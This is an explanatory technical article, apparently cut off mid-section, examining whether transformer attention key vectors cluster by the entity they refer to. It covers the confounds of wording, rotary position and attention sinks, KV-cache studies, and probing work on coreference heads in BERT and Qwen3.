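# Do attention key vectors cluster by the entity they refer to? Evidence, controls and tests in transformer language models

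## Key vectors, mentions and what the question asks

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer architecture for machine translation, and it is now standard for large language models. Its central mechanism, attention, moves information between tokens. Each token has vectors called keys and vectors called queries. The better a later token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more information flows from the earlier token to the later one.

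Texts often refer to the same person or thing several times in different words. A story might introduce a woman as "Ruth", then call her "the pilot" and later "she". Each of these expressions has its own keys. The question is whether those keys lie close together because all three expressions refer to Ruth. This is hard to answer because two keys can also be close for other reasons, such as a repeated word.

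### One attention head, step by step

At each layer, the model has one vector for each token, called its hidden state. The hidden state starts as an embedding, a learned vector that is the same for every occurrence of that token, and each layer adds another vector to it. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the hidden state as a stream that the model's components read from and write their results to. A model may have 12 to 96 layers, or more.

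An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For a token at position i with hidden state x_i, one head does the following:

1. It multiplies x_i by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query q_i = x_i W_Q, a key k_i = x_i W_K and a value v_i = x_i W_V.
2. It takes the dot product of the query q_i with the key k_j of every token j from the start of the text up to i itself. (To get a dot product, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results.) It divides each dot product by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. The result is the attention score.
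3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each value v_j by its weight and adds up the products. One more matrix brings the output of all the heads back to the size of the hidden state, and the layer adds it to x_i.

The model of Vaswani and colleagues had a hidden state with 512 entries and 8 heads per layer, and each key and query had 64 entries. Dividing the dot products by √64 = 8 is meant to keep the scores moderate. If the entries of two vectors are independent and random with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, the number of entries in each vector. Very large scores would push the softmax into a range where training progresses slowly.

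The keys that one head computes at one layer make up a key space. Each head has its own matrix W_K, so two tokens can be close together in one head's key space and far apart in another's.

In the original transformer design, every attention head has its own keys. Grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (2023) introduced, saves memory by dividing a layer's query heads into groups that each share a single key head and a single value head. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes the scheme as nearly ubiquitous in modern open-source models. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that a model built on LLaMA3 has 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys per layer, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 query heads and 4 sets. The LLaMA3-based model therefore has 8 key spaces per layer to examine instead of 32, and each serves four heads whose queries may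 match on quite different properties of a token.

Step 2 stops at token i. This restriction is the causal mask, which Vaswani and colleagues implement by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights become zero. Since no layer passes information from later tokens to earlier ones, a token's hidden state and key depend only on that token and the ones before it.

Because of the mask, a word's key can reflect what the word refers to only if the information that settles the reference comes before the word. Jurafsky and Martin compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. But the sentences are identical up to and including "it", so the key of "it" is the same in both, in every head at every layer.

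The first layer is a special case because the hidden state there is just the token's embedding, perhaps with information about position. Apart from position, the key of "she" is the same in every text, so it can't carry any information about who "she" is.

### Mentions, referents and antecedents

One short text is enough to fix the vocabulary:

"Ruth is a pilot and Clara is a mechanic. The pilot was tired because she had flown all night."

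A mention is an expression that refers to something, called its referent. "Ruth", "Clara", "The pilot" and "she" are mentions. Under the convention in the coreference chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "a pilot" in the first sentence is not a mention, because it describes Ruth rather than referring to another person. Referents are entities in the mental model a reader builds of the text, so it doesn't matter whether Ruth ever existed.

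Two mentions corefer if they have the same referent, and this relation is called coreference. "Ruth", "The pilot" and "she" corefer, but "Clara" does not corefer with any other mention. When a later mention refers back to an earlier one, the earlier mention is its antecedent. "The pilot" is an antecedent of "she", and "Ruth" is an antecedent of "The pilot".

Each token has its own key, and a mention can be several tokens long, so "The pilot" has at least two keys in every head. The last token's key is the natural one to use, because under the causal mask, only the last of the mention's tokens has a hidden state that can draw on the whole phrase.

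### The hypothesis

Stated precisely, the hypothesis is that in a given head at a given layer, the keys of two mentions with the same referent lie closer together, on average, than the keys of two mentions that have different referents but match the first pair in wording and position. If D is a distance between keys (which distance to use is a separate problem), this reads

average D(k_a, k_b) over same-referent pairs < average D(k_c, k_d) over matched different-referent pairs.

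The matching does most of the work. A lexical control is a comparison pair that shares wording as much as the tested pair does but has different referents. A positional control has the same positions, or the same distance between them, and again different referents. One pair can serve as both. Swap the two occupations in the example:

"Ruth is a mechanic and Clara is a pilot. The pilot was tired because she had flown all night."

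"Ruth" and "she" are in the same positions as before, but "she" now refers to Clara. The hypothesis predicts that the keys of "Ruth" and "she" are closer together in the first version than in the second.

Because of the causal mask, the key of "Ruth", the first word of both versions, is the same in both, so any change in the distance must come from the key of "she". The mask also limits what the two keys could have in common, since the model computes the key of the opening "Ruth" before anything in the text has connected Ruth with flying. For "she" to end up near "Ruth" because of who she is, attention in an earlier layer must have moved information from Ruth's position to the position of "she", directly or through the tokens in between, and W_K must then have preserved it. The hypothesis is therefore plausible for middle and late layers but cannot hold for the first.

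The claim also concerns particular heads, because a model has many key spaces and keys for the same entity could cluster in only a few of them.

### Why it would matter if keys were close

Attention scores depend on a token only through its key. If two tokens have the same key, every possible query gives them the same score, and the head cannot weight one above the other. When the keys are merely close, the scores can differ, but only by so much. Leaving out the division by √d_k, the gap for a query q is

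|q · k_a − q · k_b| = |q · (k_a − k_b)| ≤ ‖q‖ × ‖k_a − k_b‖,

that is, at most the length of the query times the distance between the keys. (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) To take invented but handy numbers, suppose keys have 64 entries, the query has length 10 and the keys are 0.8 apart. The gap is then at most 10 × 0.8 = 8, or 1 after the division by √64. Softmax turns a gap of 1 into a ratio of e, so neither token can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of the other.

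Having similar keys for every mention of a person would help a model keep track of people. To retrieve information about Ruth, a later token could use one query to attend to "Ruth", "The pilot" and "she". The values at the three positions can differ even when the keys agree, so the head could collect different information from each mention.

The converse of the bound does not hold, because two keys can be far apart and still get equal scores from the queries that actually occur. This happens when the keys differ only along a direction in which those queries have no component. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (1, 5) are 5 apart, but the query (3, 0) gives both a score of 3. A head could therefore score all mentions of Ruth equally even if their keys are not close by any ordinary measure.

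### Attention to an antecedent does not require clustering

It is tempting to reason that if "she" attends to "Maria", the two must be close in key space. They needn't be. Take the sentence "Maria left because she was tired" and a head with two-dimensional keys:

| Vector | Value |
|---|---|
| key of "Maria" | (1, 0) |
| key of "she" | (0, 1) |
| query of "she" | (3, 0) |

The dot product of the query of "she" with the key of "Maria" is 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3, and with the key of "she" itself it is 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. If these were the only two tokens, and again without the scaling, "Maria" would receive about 95% of the attention weight. This head links the pronoun to its antecedent even though their keys are orthogonal.

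Conversely, identical keys don't guarantee that a head will attend preferentially from one mention to the other. If "Maria" and "she" both have the key (1, 0) and the query of "she" is (0, 3), both scores are 0, so the head attends to "Maria" no more than to any other token that scores 0.

Attention from a token to its antecedent doesn't by itself show that the two are similar, because W_Q and W_K let a head learn to match any property on the query side with any other property on the key side. The idea that it does probably comes from a simpler version of attention, which Jurafsky and Martin use to begin their explanation. That version has no separate matrices. The score is the dot product of two hidden states, so a token draws most on the tokens most similar to it, and attention to an antecedent would be evidence of similarity.

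Trained models use that freedom. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke attention scores in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku down into contributions from pairs of interpretable features. In the heads that connect "Sally" to the preceding "Aunt" in a prompt about "Aunt Sally", the scores came mostly from a "first name" feature on the query side paired with a different feature, "title preceding name", on the key side. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. When they projected queries and keys onto the directions that encode category, the largest remaining difference was between queries as a group and keys as a group. Matching queries and keys lined up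 only along the further dimensions.

A head that reliably attends from pronouns to their antecedents is evidence about how queries match keys. Testing whether keys cluster by entity requires separate measurements that compare keys with each other.

Even an accurate measurement of the distances between key vectors would not show whether the model's output depends on how they cluster. To test that, researchers have to intervene, for example with activation patching. They replace an internal vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from a run on a different input, and observe how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving activations from "The Louvre is in", writing them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checking how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

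### The rival explanations

Four other things could bring the keys of coreferring mentions together. The mentions may contain the same token, in which case they start from the same embedding regardless of what they refer to. They may be near each other, and so share most of their context and have similar positions. Position matters more in models with rotary position embedding, which rotates each key by an angle that depends on its place in the text. The keys may encode an order index, which is the entity's rank in order of introduction ("the first person in this text"), without encoding who that person is. Or the mentions may share a type, such as female or animate, so that "she" is as close to any other woman's name as it is to "Ruth".

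These rival explanations are hard to rule out because, in ordinary text, most of the properties they rely on go together with coreference. Coreference systems before neural ones relied on this. Jurafsky and Martin list the clues such systems used, including exact string match, the distance between mentions, number, gender and animacy. A pronoun also usually refers to something introduced no more than a sentence or two earlier. Pairs of coreferring mentions from a newspaper would therefore differ from random pairs in nearly all these respects at once, and their keys could be closer on average even in a model that did not represent referents.

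Small changes of wording can separate some of the factors. In the lecture slides *Coreference*, O'Connor (2021) compares "I saw a house. The house was red." with "I saw a house. The other house was red." The word "house" occurs twice in both, but it refers to the same building only in the first. Swapping the occupations in the Ruth and Clara text keeps wording and position fixed, and because both characters are women, gender can't explain a difference either. Order index still can, because "she" refers to the first person introduced in one version and the second person in the other. A key for "she" that encoded only that rank would move towards or away from the key for "Ruth" exactly as the hypothesis predicts.

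Some evidence supports this last worry. Lee and colleagues gave models prompts that list nine objects, each in its own labelled box. In heads that found the right box, they identified directions along which the keys of the box labels cluster by their position in the list.

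## How wording and position make key vectors alike

Researchers have measured the effects of wording and position, two of the rival explanations, fairly directly. Most of the measurements come from engineering work on the KV cache, the memory where a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This cache grows very large for long texts, so engineers want to know when two keys are similar enough to merge or reuse. Their studies show how similar two keys can be for reasons unrelated to coreference, which was not the subject of the work.

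### The word itself

Each layer adds to a token's hidden state without erasing the embedding it started from. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *KVCOMM* that information about the original token therefore remains at every layer, so tokens with similar embeddings should have similar keys. Their method relies on this to let several copies of one model working on a shared task reuse each other's cached keys and values.

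To check the claim, Ye and colleagues drew 4,000 tokens at random from a model's vocabulary and picked the 300 pairs with the closest embeddings. They split the pairs into three equal groups ("near", "mid" and "far"), put the same text in front of every token, and measured the distance between each pair's keys at each layer. Keys in the near group were consistently closer together than keys in the other two groups, and Ye and colleagues describe the correlation between embedding distance and key distance as high.

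Both tokens of a pair had the same position and the same preceding text, so any difference between their keys came from the tokens alone. But even the "far" pairs were among the closest pairs that could be formed from 4,000 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how far apart the keys of two unrelated words lie. Ye and colleagues don't name the model they used.

They back the measurement with a proof. If two tokens with embeddings x and x′ follow the same text, their keys k and k′ at layer l satisfy

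‖k − k′‖ ≤ C × (1 + σ_1)(1 + σ_2) … (1 + σ_{l−1}) × ‖x − x′‖,

where C is a constant for the layer and σ_j limits how much layer j can magnify a difference. This is weaker than it looks because the product grows quickly. If every σ were 0.5, twenty layers would multiply the embedding gap by about 3,300. The bound therefore allows similar words to have very different keys in deep layers, and it is the measurements that suggest they don't.

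When a text repeats a word, both occurrences have the same token embedding, so only context and position can make their keys differ. Ye and colleagues placed the same token after ten different texts and found that its key changed by amounts that depended on the text. A key could therefore reflect what the word refers to.

But they also found that context changes the keys of similar words in similar ways. When they moved two tokens from one preceding text to another, the closer the tokens' embeddings were, the more similarly their keys changed. If this holds for ordinary nouns, a new context will shift the keys of "pilot" and "captain" in much the same direction. Subtracting each word's average key would then not fully remove the influence of wording, because the part of the key that varies with context also depends on the word.

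### Recovering the word from the cache

Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, tested how much a cached vector reveals about its token. They fitted a linear map from the vectors cached at one layer to the tokens' embeddings. For each new token, they applied the map and found the nearest embedding in the whole vocabulary, counting the result as correct only if it belonged to that exact token.

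Accuracy was typically between 0.5 and 0.8. It dipped in the middle layers but never fell below 0.20 at any layer of any tested model. Chance accuracy is practically zero, since a vocabulary can have more than 160,000 entries. The decoder was deliberately simple, so a better one might recover more.

Kimi-VL, a model that processes images and text, had the highest accuracy, with 1.000 at the first layer and 0.975 and 0.934 at the next two. These scores need separate treatment because Kimi-VL doesn't cache ordinary keys. It uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector of 512 entries per token and layer, together with 64 entries that carry position. The model expands the compressed vector into keys and values for the individual heads only when it computes attention, so a perfect score for the compressed vector doesn't mean that any single head's key identifies the word.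 A perfect score is also expected at the first layer, because the compressed vector there depends only on the token.

Even for models with ordinary keys, Kvedaras and Rasymas seem to have decoded from all the heads of a layer together. Qwen3-8B, for instance, has 8 key heads per layer, and each key has 128 entries, so the decoder could use 1,024 numbers. A single head's keys might hold much less information about the word.

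A linear map can recover a property that barely affects the distance between keys. Suppose that changing a word alters one entry of a key by 1, while other properties alter the remaining entries by 100. A linear map could still recover the word, but the word would have little effect on distance. The decoding results therefore show that information about wording is present at nearly every depth, while the evidence that wording affects distance comes from Ye and colleagues. The dip in decoding accuracy matters because middle layers are among the places where clustering by entity is plausible. Wording may be a weaker alternative explanation for clusters there, but with accuracy still at 0.20 or more, it remains a possible one.

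### What rotary position embedding does to a key

Many current models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, use rotary position embedding. The head groups the entries of a key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. Pair m has a fixed frequency θ_m, and for a token at position p the head rotates the pair by p × θ_m radians. High-frequency pairs rotate a lot from one token to the next, while low-frequency pairs hardly rotate. The head also rotates queries in this way.

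Suppose that, before rotation, the head computes the same key u at two positions s and t. How similar are the two keys after rotation?

1. Let r_m be the length of pair m. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so the pair has length r_m at both positions.
2. One copy of the pair has turned by sθ_m and the other by tθ_m, so the angle between them is (s − t)θ_m.
3. The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Pair m therefore contributes r_m² cos((s − t)θ_m).
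4. Adding up the pairs gives the dot product of the two whole keys:

(R_s u) · (R_t u) = Σ_m r_m² cos((s − t)θ_m),

where R_s and R_t stand for the rotations at the two positions. Both keys have squared length Σ_m r_m². Dividing by it gives their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The result is an average of the terms cos((s − t)θ_m), weighted by the squared lengths of the pairs.

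Two keys with identical content can be nearly orthogonal when they are at different positions. Suppose a small key has two pairs of coordinates, equal in length, which rotary position embedding rotates at frequencies of 1 and 0.01 radians per token. At a distance of 3 tokens, the fast pair contributes cos(3) ≈ −0.990 and the slow pair cos(0.03) ≈ 0.9996. The cosine similarity of the two keys is the average of these values, about 0.005.

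A real head has many more pairs, which smooths the values. The last column of this table assumes 64 pairs of equal length, with frequencies that fall by a constant ratio from 1 to about 0.0001, a common choice.

| Distance in tokens | Cosine similarity, 2 pairs | Cosine similarity, 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
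| 100 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

With two pairs, the keys are almost orthogonal at distance 3 and nearly identical again at distance 6, when the fast pair has rotated almost full circle. With 64 pairs, the similarity keeps falling over the distances shown, quickly at first and then more slowly. By 100 tokens, rotation alone has halved the similarity of two keys that were identical before rotation.

In actual heads, a key's length isn't spread evenly over the pairs. If the slow pair in the small example had nine times the squared length of the fast one, the similarity between keys 3 positions apart would be 0.80 instead of 0.005. So position can dominate the distances between keys in one head and hardly matter in another, depending on which pairs make up most of the keys' length.

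### Keys before and after rotation

Anyone measuring distances between keys has to choose which version of the key to use. Kvedaras and Rasymas distinguish the direct output of the key matrix, the key after normalisation (Qwen3 rescales each head's key), and the key after rotation, which is usually the version stored in the cache.

Keys taken before rotation are a better guide to whether a head computes the same content for two mentions, regardless of their positions in the text. These keys can still contain some positional information, because earlier layers can write it into the hidden state. The model computes attention scores by comparing queries with keys after rotation, so the bound on the difference between two scores, based on the distance between their keys, applies to the rotated keys. Two mentions with the same key before rotation can still get different scores from the same query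 because one is further away from it.

Ye and colleagues report that positional rotation can separate two copies of a key by orders of magnitude more than the change in context they wanted to measure, so they always undo it first. In one of their tests, four copies of the coding model Qwen-Coder-2.5-7B shared text. When a copy reused cached vectors without correction, their cosine similarity to the correct ones fell below 0.8. With corrections for both position and context, it was about 0.92 for keys. The tokens and passage were the same, so wording can't explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of position from that of context.

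Rotation also causes trouble for linear maps fitted to keys. Kvedaras and Rasymas trained maps that convert the cache of Kimi-VL into the cache of Kimi-Linear, a model whose attention layers don't rotate their keys, using texts of up to about 8,000 tokens. They then hid an access code in longer texts. With maps trained on vectors taken before normalisation and rotation, Kimi-Linear found the code 95% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 83% at 64,000. With maps trained on vectors taken after both steps, it found the code 25% and 0% of the time. Their explanation is that the maps had learned to undo the rotation only at positions that occurred in training. For two Qwen models that rotate their keys in the same way, using vectors from before or after these steps made almost no difference up to 128,000 tokens.

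Decoding tokens still worked about as well from the cached, rotated vector as from the raw one, with accuracies within 0.03 of each other at each layer. Slowly rotating pairs of dimensions probably explain much of this, since they are nearly the same at every position. In some of the models, only part of the cached vector rotates.

### Neighbouring tokens

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CentroidKV*, compress the cache by merging similar keys into averages. To find where similar keys occur in a text, they first ran Llama-2-7B-32K on passages of about 4,000 tokens from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, and computed the cosine similarity between keys. Across layers and heads, tokens with similar keys tended to be close together in the text. Within a window of 256 tokens, average similarity generally fell with distance, and it fell more slowly at longer distances.

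This pattern isn't clear evidence that keys track the local topic, because rotation alone probably produces part of it. Hu and colleagues don't state whether they took the keys before or after rotation, but their algorithm passes the same keys to the attention calculation and to the clustering step. Attention in Llama 2 needs rotated keys, so the clustered keys were probably rotated too. The column for 64 pairs in the table above has much the same shape, even though it describes keys whose content never changes.

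Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, which probably also contributes. The published curve can't separate the two effects. Because it averages over heads, it also can't show whether the pattern holds across heads or comes mainly from those in which the fast pairs account for most of the vector's length.

Hu and colleagues also tested the method on RULER, a benchmark that includes finding items hidden in long texts. With the full cache, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 100% on two versions of a task with several hidden items. With half the cache, it still scored 99% on one version but only 5% on the other, in which the items were long random identifiers. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of separating tokens without meaningful content when clustering by cosine similarity. If they are right, strings that identify different things can have keys close enough to merge. Merging can't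 be the only cause of the drop, because SnapKV and PyramidKV, which discard tokens instead, also fell to 23% and 18% on that version.

### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a large share of attention whatever they mean. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, count a token as a sink if it receives an unusually high attention weight (typically in the top tenth) from a large share of the other tokens, with the threshold for that share set between 30% and 50%. In Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral and Gemma, the sink is the special token that marks the beginning of the text, and it typically receives 30 to 40% of the attention. In Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2, several tokens are sinks, and each receives around 10 to 15%. Ordinary tokens such as commas and articles can also be sinks.

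The first token gets a lot of attention even though its key is often short. This sink key can still get a high score because it points in roughly the same direction as most queries, and a dot product is the product of two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For a query of length 10, a sink key of length 2 at a cosine of 0.9 gets a score of 10 × 2 × 0.9 = 18, before scaling. A key four times as long at a cosine of 0.1 gets 10 × 8 × 0.1 = 8.

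The causal mask gives the first token a clearer advantage than rotary position embedding does, because the first token is the only one that every token in the text can attend to. Ruscio and colleagues think rotary position embedding favours the first token because the rotation at position 0 is zero. This is doubtful, because when queries and keys both rotate, their dot product depends only on the distance between their positions, so numbering the tokens from 1,000 instead of 0 would leave every score unchanged.

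Sinks can create clusters that look like entities. If "The" is a sink in some head, its key probably has the same unusual features in "The pilot" and "The mechanic". Averaging the keys over all the tokens of each mention would then bring the averages for Ruth and Clara closer together without any change in the keys of "pilot" and "mechanic". Using only the last token of each mention avoids this.

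The first word of a text needs care for the same reason. In the example about Ruth and Clara, that word is "Ruth". If a model puts no special token before the text, "Ruth" is in the first position, which may make its key unusual. That key would then lie far from the key of "she", even in a head that otherwise grouped mentions by referent.

Clustering all the keys of a text can also fail if the sinks are very different from everything else, because the algorithm may put the sinks in one cluster and all other tokens in a second. Any two mentions would then share a cluster, even if they referred to different entities. Hu and colleagues excluded the first 16 tokens from clustering, though they did this to protect the model's performance.

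### Key length and shared directions

Keys differ in length, with sinks as an extreme case, and ordinary (Euclidean) distance is sensitive to length. Two keys of length 1 at right angles to each other are about 1.4 apart, while two keys of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 3.2 apart. The perpendicular pair is therefore closer by Euclidean distance, even though the other pair is almost parallel.

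If a head gave pronouns short keys and names long ones, all the pronouns would appear to form a tight cluster. The key for "she" would be closer to the keys for "he", "it" and every other "she" than to the key for "Ruth". The cluster would reflect word type, even if it looked like a grouping by entity in a text where most of the pronouns refer to the same person.

Cosine similarity avoids this problem by ignoring key length, but it then misses differences in length that affect attention scores. If two keys point the same way and one is twice as long, their cosine similarity is 1, yet every query gives the longer key twice the score. Normalisation like Qwen3's reduces such differences before attention scores are computed, so the problem should be smaller in models that use it.

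Cosine similarity can also be high because all the keys in a head share a large common component. For example, the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their second entries have opposite signs. Centring the keys, by subtracting their average from each one, removes the shared component. Without centring, every pair will look similar, so a cosine of 0.9 between the keys for "Ruth" and "she" means little until we know the typical value for unrelated tokens in the same head.

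### Why these effects look like coreference

In ordinary text, mentions of the same entity are usually more alike in wording and closer together than mentions of different entities. The two occurrences of "Ruth" in "Ruth called her sister. Ruth was late" start from the same embedding and are a few tokens apart, so their keys could be similar even if the model did not represent Ruth at all.

The errors can also go the other way. In "Clara said she was ready, but Ruth said she was not", the natural reading is that each woman speaks about herself. The two occurrences of "she" then refer to different people, but wording makes their keys alike because they have the same embedding and nearly parallel contexts. "Ruth" and the second "she" refer to the same person but have different embeddings. Position favours this correct pair, which is 2 tokens apart, while the two pronouns are 7 tokens apart,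 counting the comma as a token. Which pair has the more similar keys depends on how strongly the head responds to each factor, and either result is possible in a head that doesn't encode referents.

An average over ordinary text mixes cases of both kinds. In the same head, keys might seem to cluster by entity in news reports that repeat surnames, but show no clustering, or even the reverse, in a novel full of pronouns. We couldn't tell from either result whether the head represents referents, so the test needs matched texts.

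## Attention heads that link pronouns to their antecedents

Since at least 2018, researchers have searched transformers for attention heads that connect a pronoun to the person it refers to. The early studies only examined attention weights. More recent ones change the model's internal vectors and measure how the output changes. These studies help show which heads are worth examining and what the keys in those heads must contain, but they don't compare the keys of two mentions.

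### A coreference head in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the 144 heads of BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in masked words. BERT has no causal mask, so its tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and a pronoun's key can reflect words that come after it.

The texts came from CoNLL-2012, a standard collection in which annotators marked coreferring mentions. Clark and colleagues cut each document to 128 tokens. For every mention with an antecedent, they took its main word ("pilot" in "the tired pilot", or the pronoun itself) and found the other word it attended to most. They counted a hit if that was the main word of any of the mention's antecedents.

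They compared the heads with three simple rules. One picks the nearest other mention, and another picks the nearest mention with the same main word. The third rule is a series of sieves: it looks for a mention with exactly the same wording, then for one with the same main word, then for one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally accepts any mention. It picks the nearest mention that passes the earliest possible sieve. These are the accuracies in per cent:

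| Method | All mentions | Pronouns | Proper names | Other noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest with same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rule-based sieves | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Best head (layer 5, head 4) | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The first two rules are early versions of positional and lexical controls. The best head outperforms both, so neither nearness nor repeated words alone can explain its performance. Clark and colleagues suggest that the head does well on ordinary noun phrases because it can match synonyms.

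But the sieves do better than the head on every type of mention, although they use only wording, grammatical agreement and nearness. A head whose queries and keys matched on those properties could plausibly reach 65% without representing any referents. (The comparison is a little unfair to the head, which chooses among all the words in the text while the rules choose only among mentions.)

The scoring also counts some matches between identical words as correct. In "Ruth said she was tired because she had flown all night", the second "she" has two antecedents, "Ruth" and the first "she", and attention to either counts. This is how a rule that matches repeated words can get 47% of pronouns right. The head's 64% therefore doesn't measure how often it connected a pronoun to a name, which is harder and more useful for studying key vectors.

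A head's attention to a token also does not show that the model uses that token. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to a separator token, and that changing this attention would barely affect the output. They excluded such special tokens when calculating accuracy, so the "most attended" word may have received only a small share of the head's total attention.

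*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies, contrasts the result with work by Lin and colleagues (2019), who found that attention weights only weakly indicate what a reflexive pronoun such as "herself" refers to. The survey also cites an experiment in which replacing the names in a coreference task changed 85% of BERT's predictions. A result about the keys of "Ruth" and "she" may therefore not carry over to "Clara" and "she", so a test needs many different names.

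### Pronouns with two possible names

A year before the BERT study, *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) tested attention heads on texts that rule out several of the easy cues. Its dataset, GAP, contains 8,908 pronoun–name pairs from Wikipedia. Each text has a pronoun and two names of the same gender, and the pronoun may refer to either person or to neither. In one text, Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's team and moves back to the city where "she" had spent her junior days.

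Repeated words can't link a pronoun to a name, and gender doesn't help when both people share it. Webster and colleagues also balanced the dataset so that the first name is the right answer about as often as the second.

They ran the texts through the encoder of an English-to-German translation transformer, which has 6 layers with 8 heads each. For each head, they picked the name that attended most to the pronoun. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of correct links that the method finds. Every person's name in the text is a candidate in the middle column, but only the two annotated names are candidates in the last column.

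| Method | F1, all names | F1, two names |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| Nearest name | 46.4 | 49.1 |
| Nearest name in the sentence structure | 59.7 | 66.7 |
| Nearest name with the same grammatical role | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| Best single head | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| Several heads combined | 56.2 | 62.3 |

Picking the nearest name is hardly better than choosing at random when there are two candidates, so the positional control works. The best head, in the fourth of six layers, scores clearly higher. Most other heads score about 46, the same as picking the nearest name.

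Grammar could still explain how the head links pronouns to their antecedents. A rule that links a subject pronoun to the nearest subject outperforms the head, and it needs no information about the people involved. However, the head isn't simply a weaker copy of this rule, because it was right where the rule was wrong in 13.4% of cases, while only the rule was right in 21.6%. If coreferring mentions have similar key vectors, a shared grammatical role might therefore be one reason.

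In Webster and colleagues' heuristic, the names attend to the pronoun, so the names supply the queries and the pronoun supplies the key. A good score therefore means that the pronoun's key matches the right name's query, and it doesn't involve the name's key. This test would be impossible in a model with a causal mask whenever the pronoun follows the name, because the name couldn't attend to the pronoun.

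Webster and colleagues also noticed that the heads specialising in coreference differ from model to model. This isn't surprising, since nothing in training ties a function to a particular position in the network. Researchers who want to examine these heads' keys must therefore find the heads again in every model, preferably using texts that aren't in the test. If they use the same texts for both, the best of many heads will score well partly by luck.

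### Symmetric and asymmetric attention

A pronoun can attend strongly to a name even when their keys are orthogonal, as in the earlier invented example with "Maria" and "she", so strong attention alone does not establish that two mentions have similar keys. Whether trained models work this way depends on their weights, which differ between BERT and the models in common use today.

Ignoring scaling and position, the attention score from token i to token j is x_i M x_jᵀ, where M = W_Q W_Kᵀ. If M is symmetric, the score from j to i is the same. M is symmetric when W_Q = W_K, for example. Each token's query is then identical to its key, and the score is the dot product of two keys. In a head with W_Q = W_K, attention from "she" to "Maria" would therefore be evidence that their keys point in similar directions.

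*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) measured how symmetric M is in dozens of trained models. The score is 1 for a perfectly symmetric matrix and close to 0 for a large random one. The median across layers was 0.51 for BERT-base, 0.17 for GPT2-medium, and 0.00 for both Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

They attribute the difference to training. BERT learns to predict masked words from the words on both sides, so each of two words can serve as context for the other. Models like Llama predict each token only from those before it, so only the earlier word can serve as context for the later one.

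This makes Clark and colleagues' result weaker evidence for the models most people would want to test. In BERT, a head that links mentions may also give them fairly similar keys, but there is no general reason to expect this in Llama or Mistral. Saponati and colleagues computed one matrix per layer, not one per head, so individual heads could still be exceptions. Even a perfectly symmetric matrix wouldn't guarantee that tokens attend most to tokens with similar keys. If W_Q = −W_K, the matrix is symmetric, but tokens give the lowest scores to tokens with keys like their own.

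### Patching queries and keys in a plural-reference circuit

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, went beyond attention weights and replaced individual vectors inside the model. Their main subject was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers. They wrote 300 beginnings of sentences like this one, which the model tends to continue with "them":

"When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at"

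Another 300 texts named an object instead of a second person, as in "Mary and her bike". People don't normally wave at a bike, so the expected pronoun is "her". The two sets had the same structure and length in tokens. Dang and colleagues kept only the plural texts for which the model predicted a plural pronoun. They then copied vectors from a "bike" run into the matching "sister" run and measured the percentage change in the probability of "them".

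Layer 23 was the only layer whose attention directly affected the prediction. Its heads 12 and 13, which Dang and colleagues call pronoun selection heads, had the strongest effect. In the "sister" texts, the final "at" attends mostly to "sister" and "Mary", with more attention on "sister". In the "bike" texts, it attends to "Mary".

The more a head attended to the second entity relative to the first, the more the model preferred the plural pronoun, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77 for the two heads. These correlations pool both sets of texts, so they may largely reflect the difference between the texts about sisters and those about bikes.

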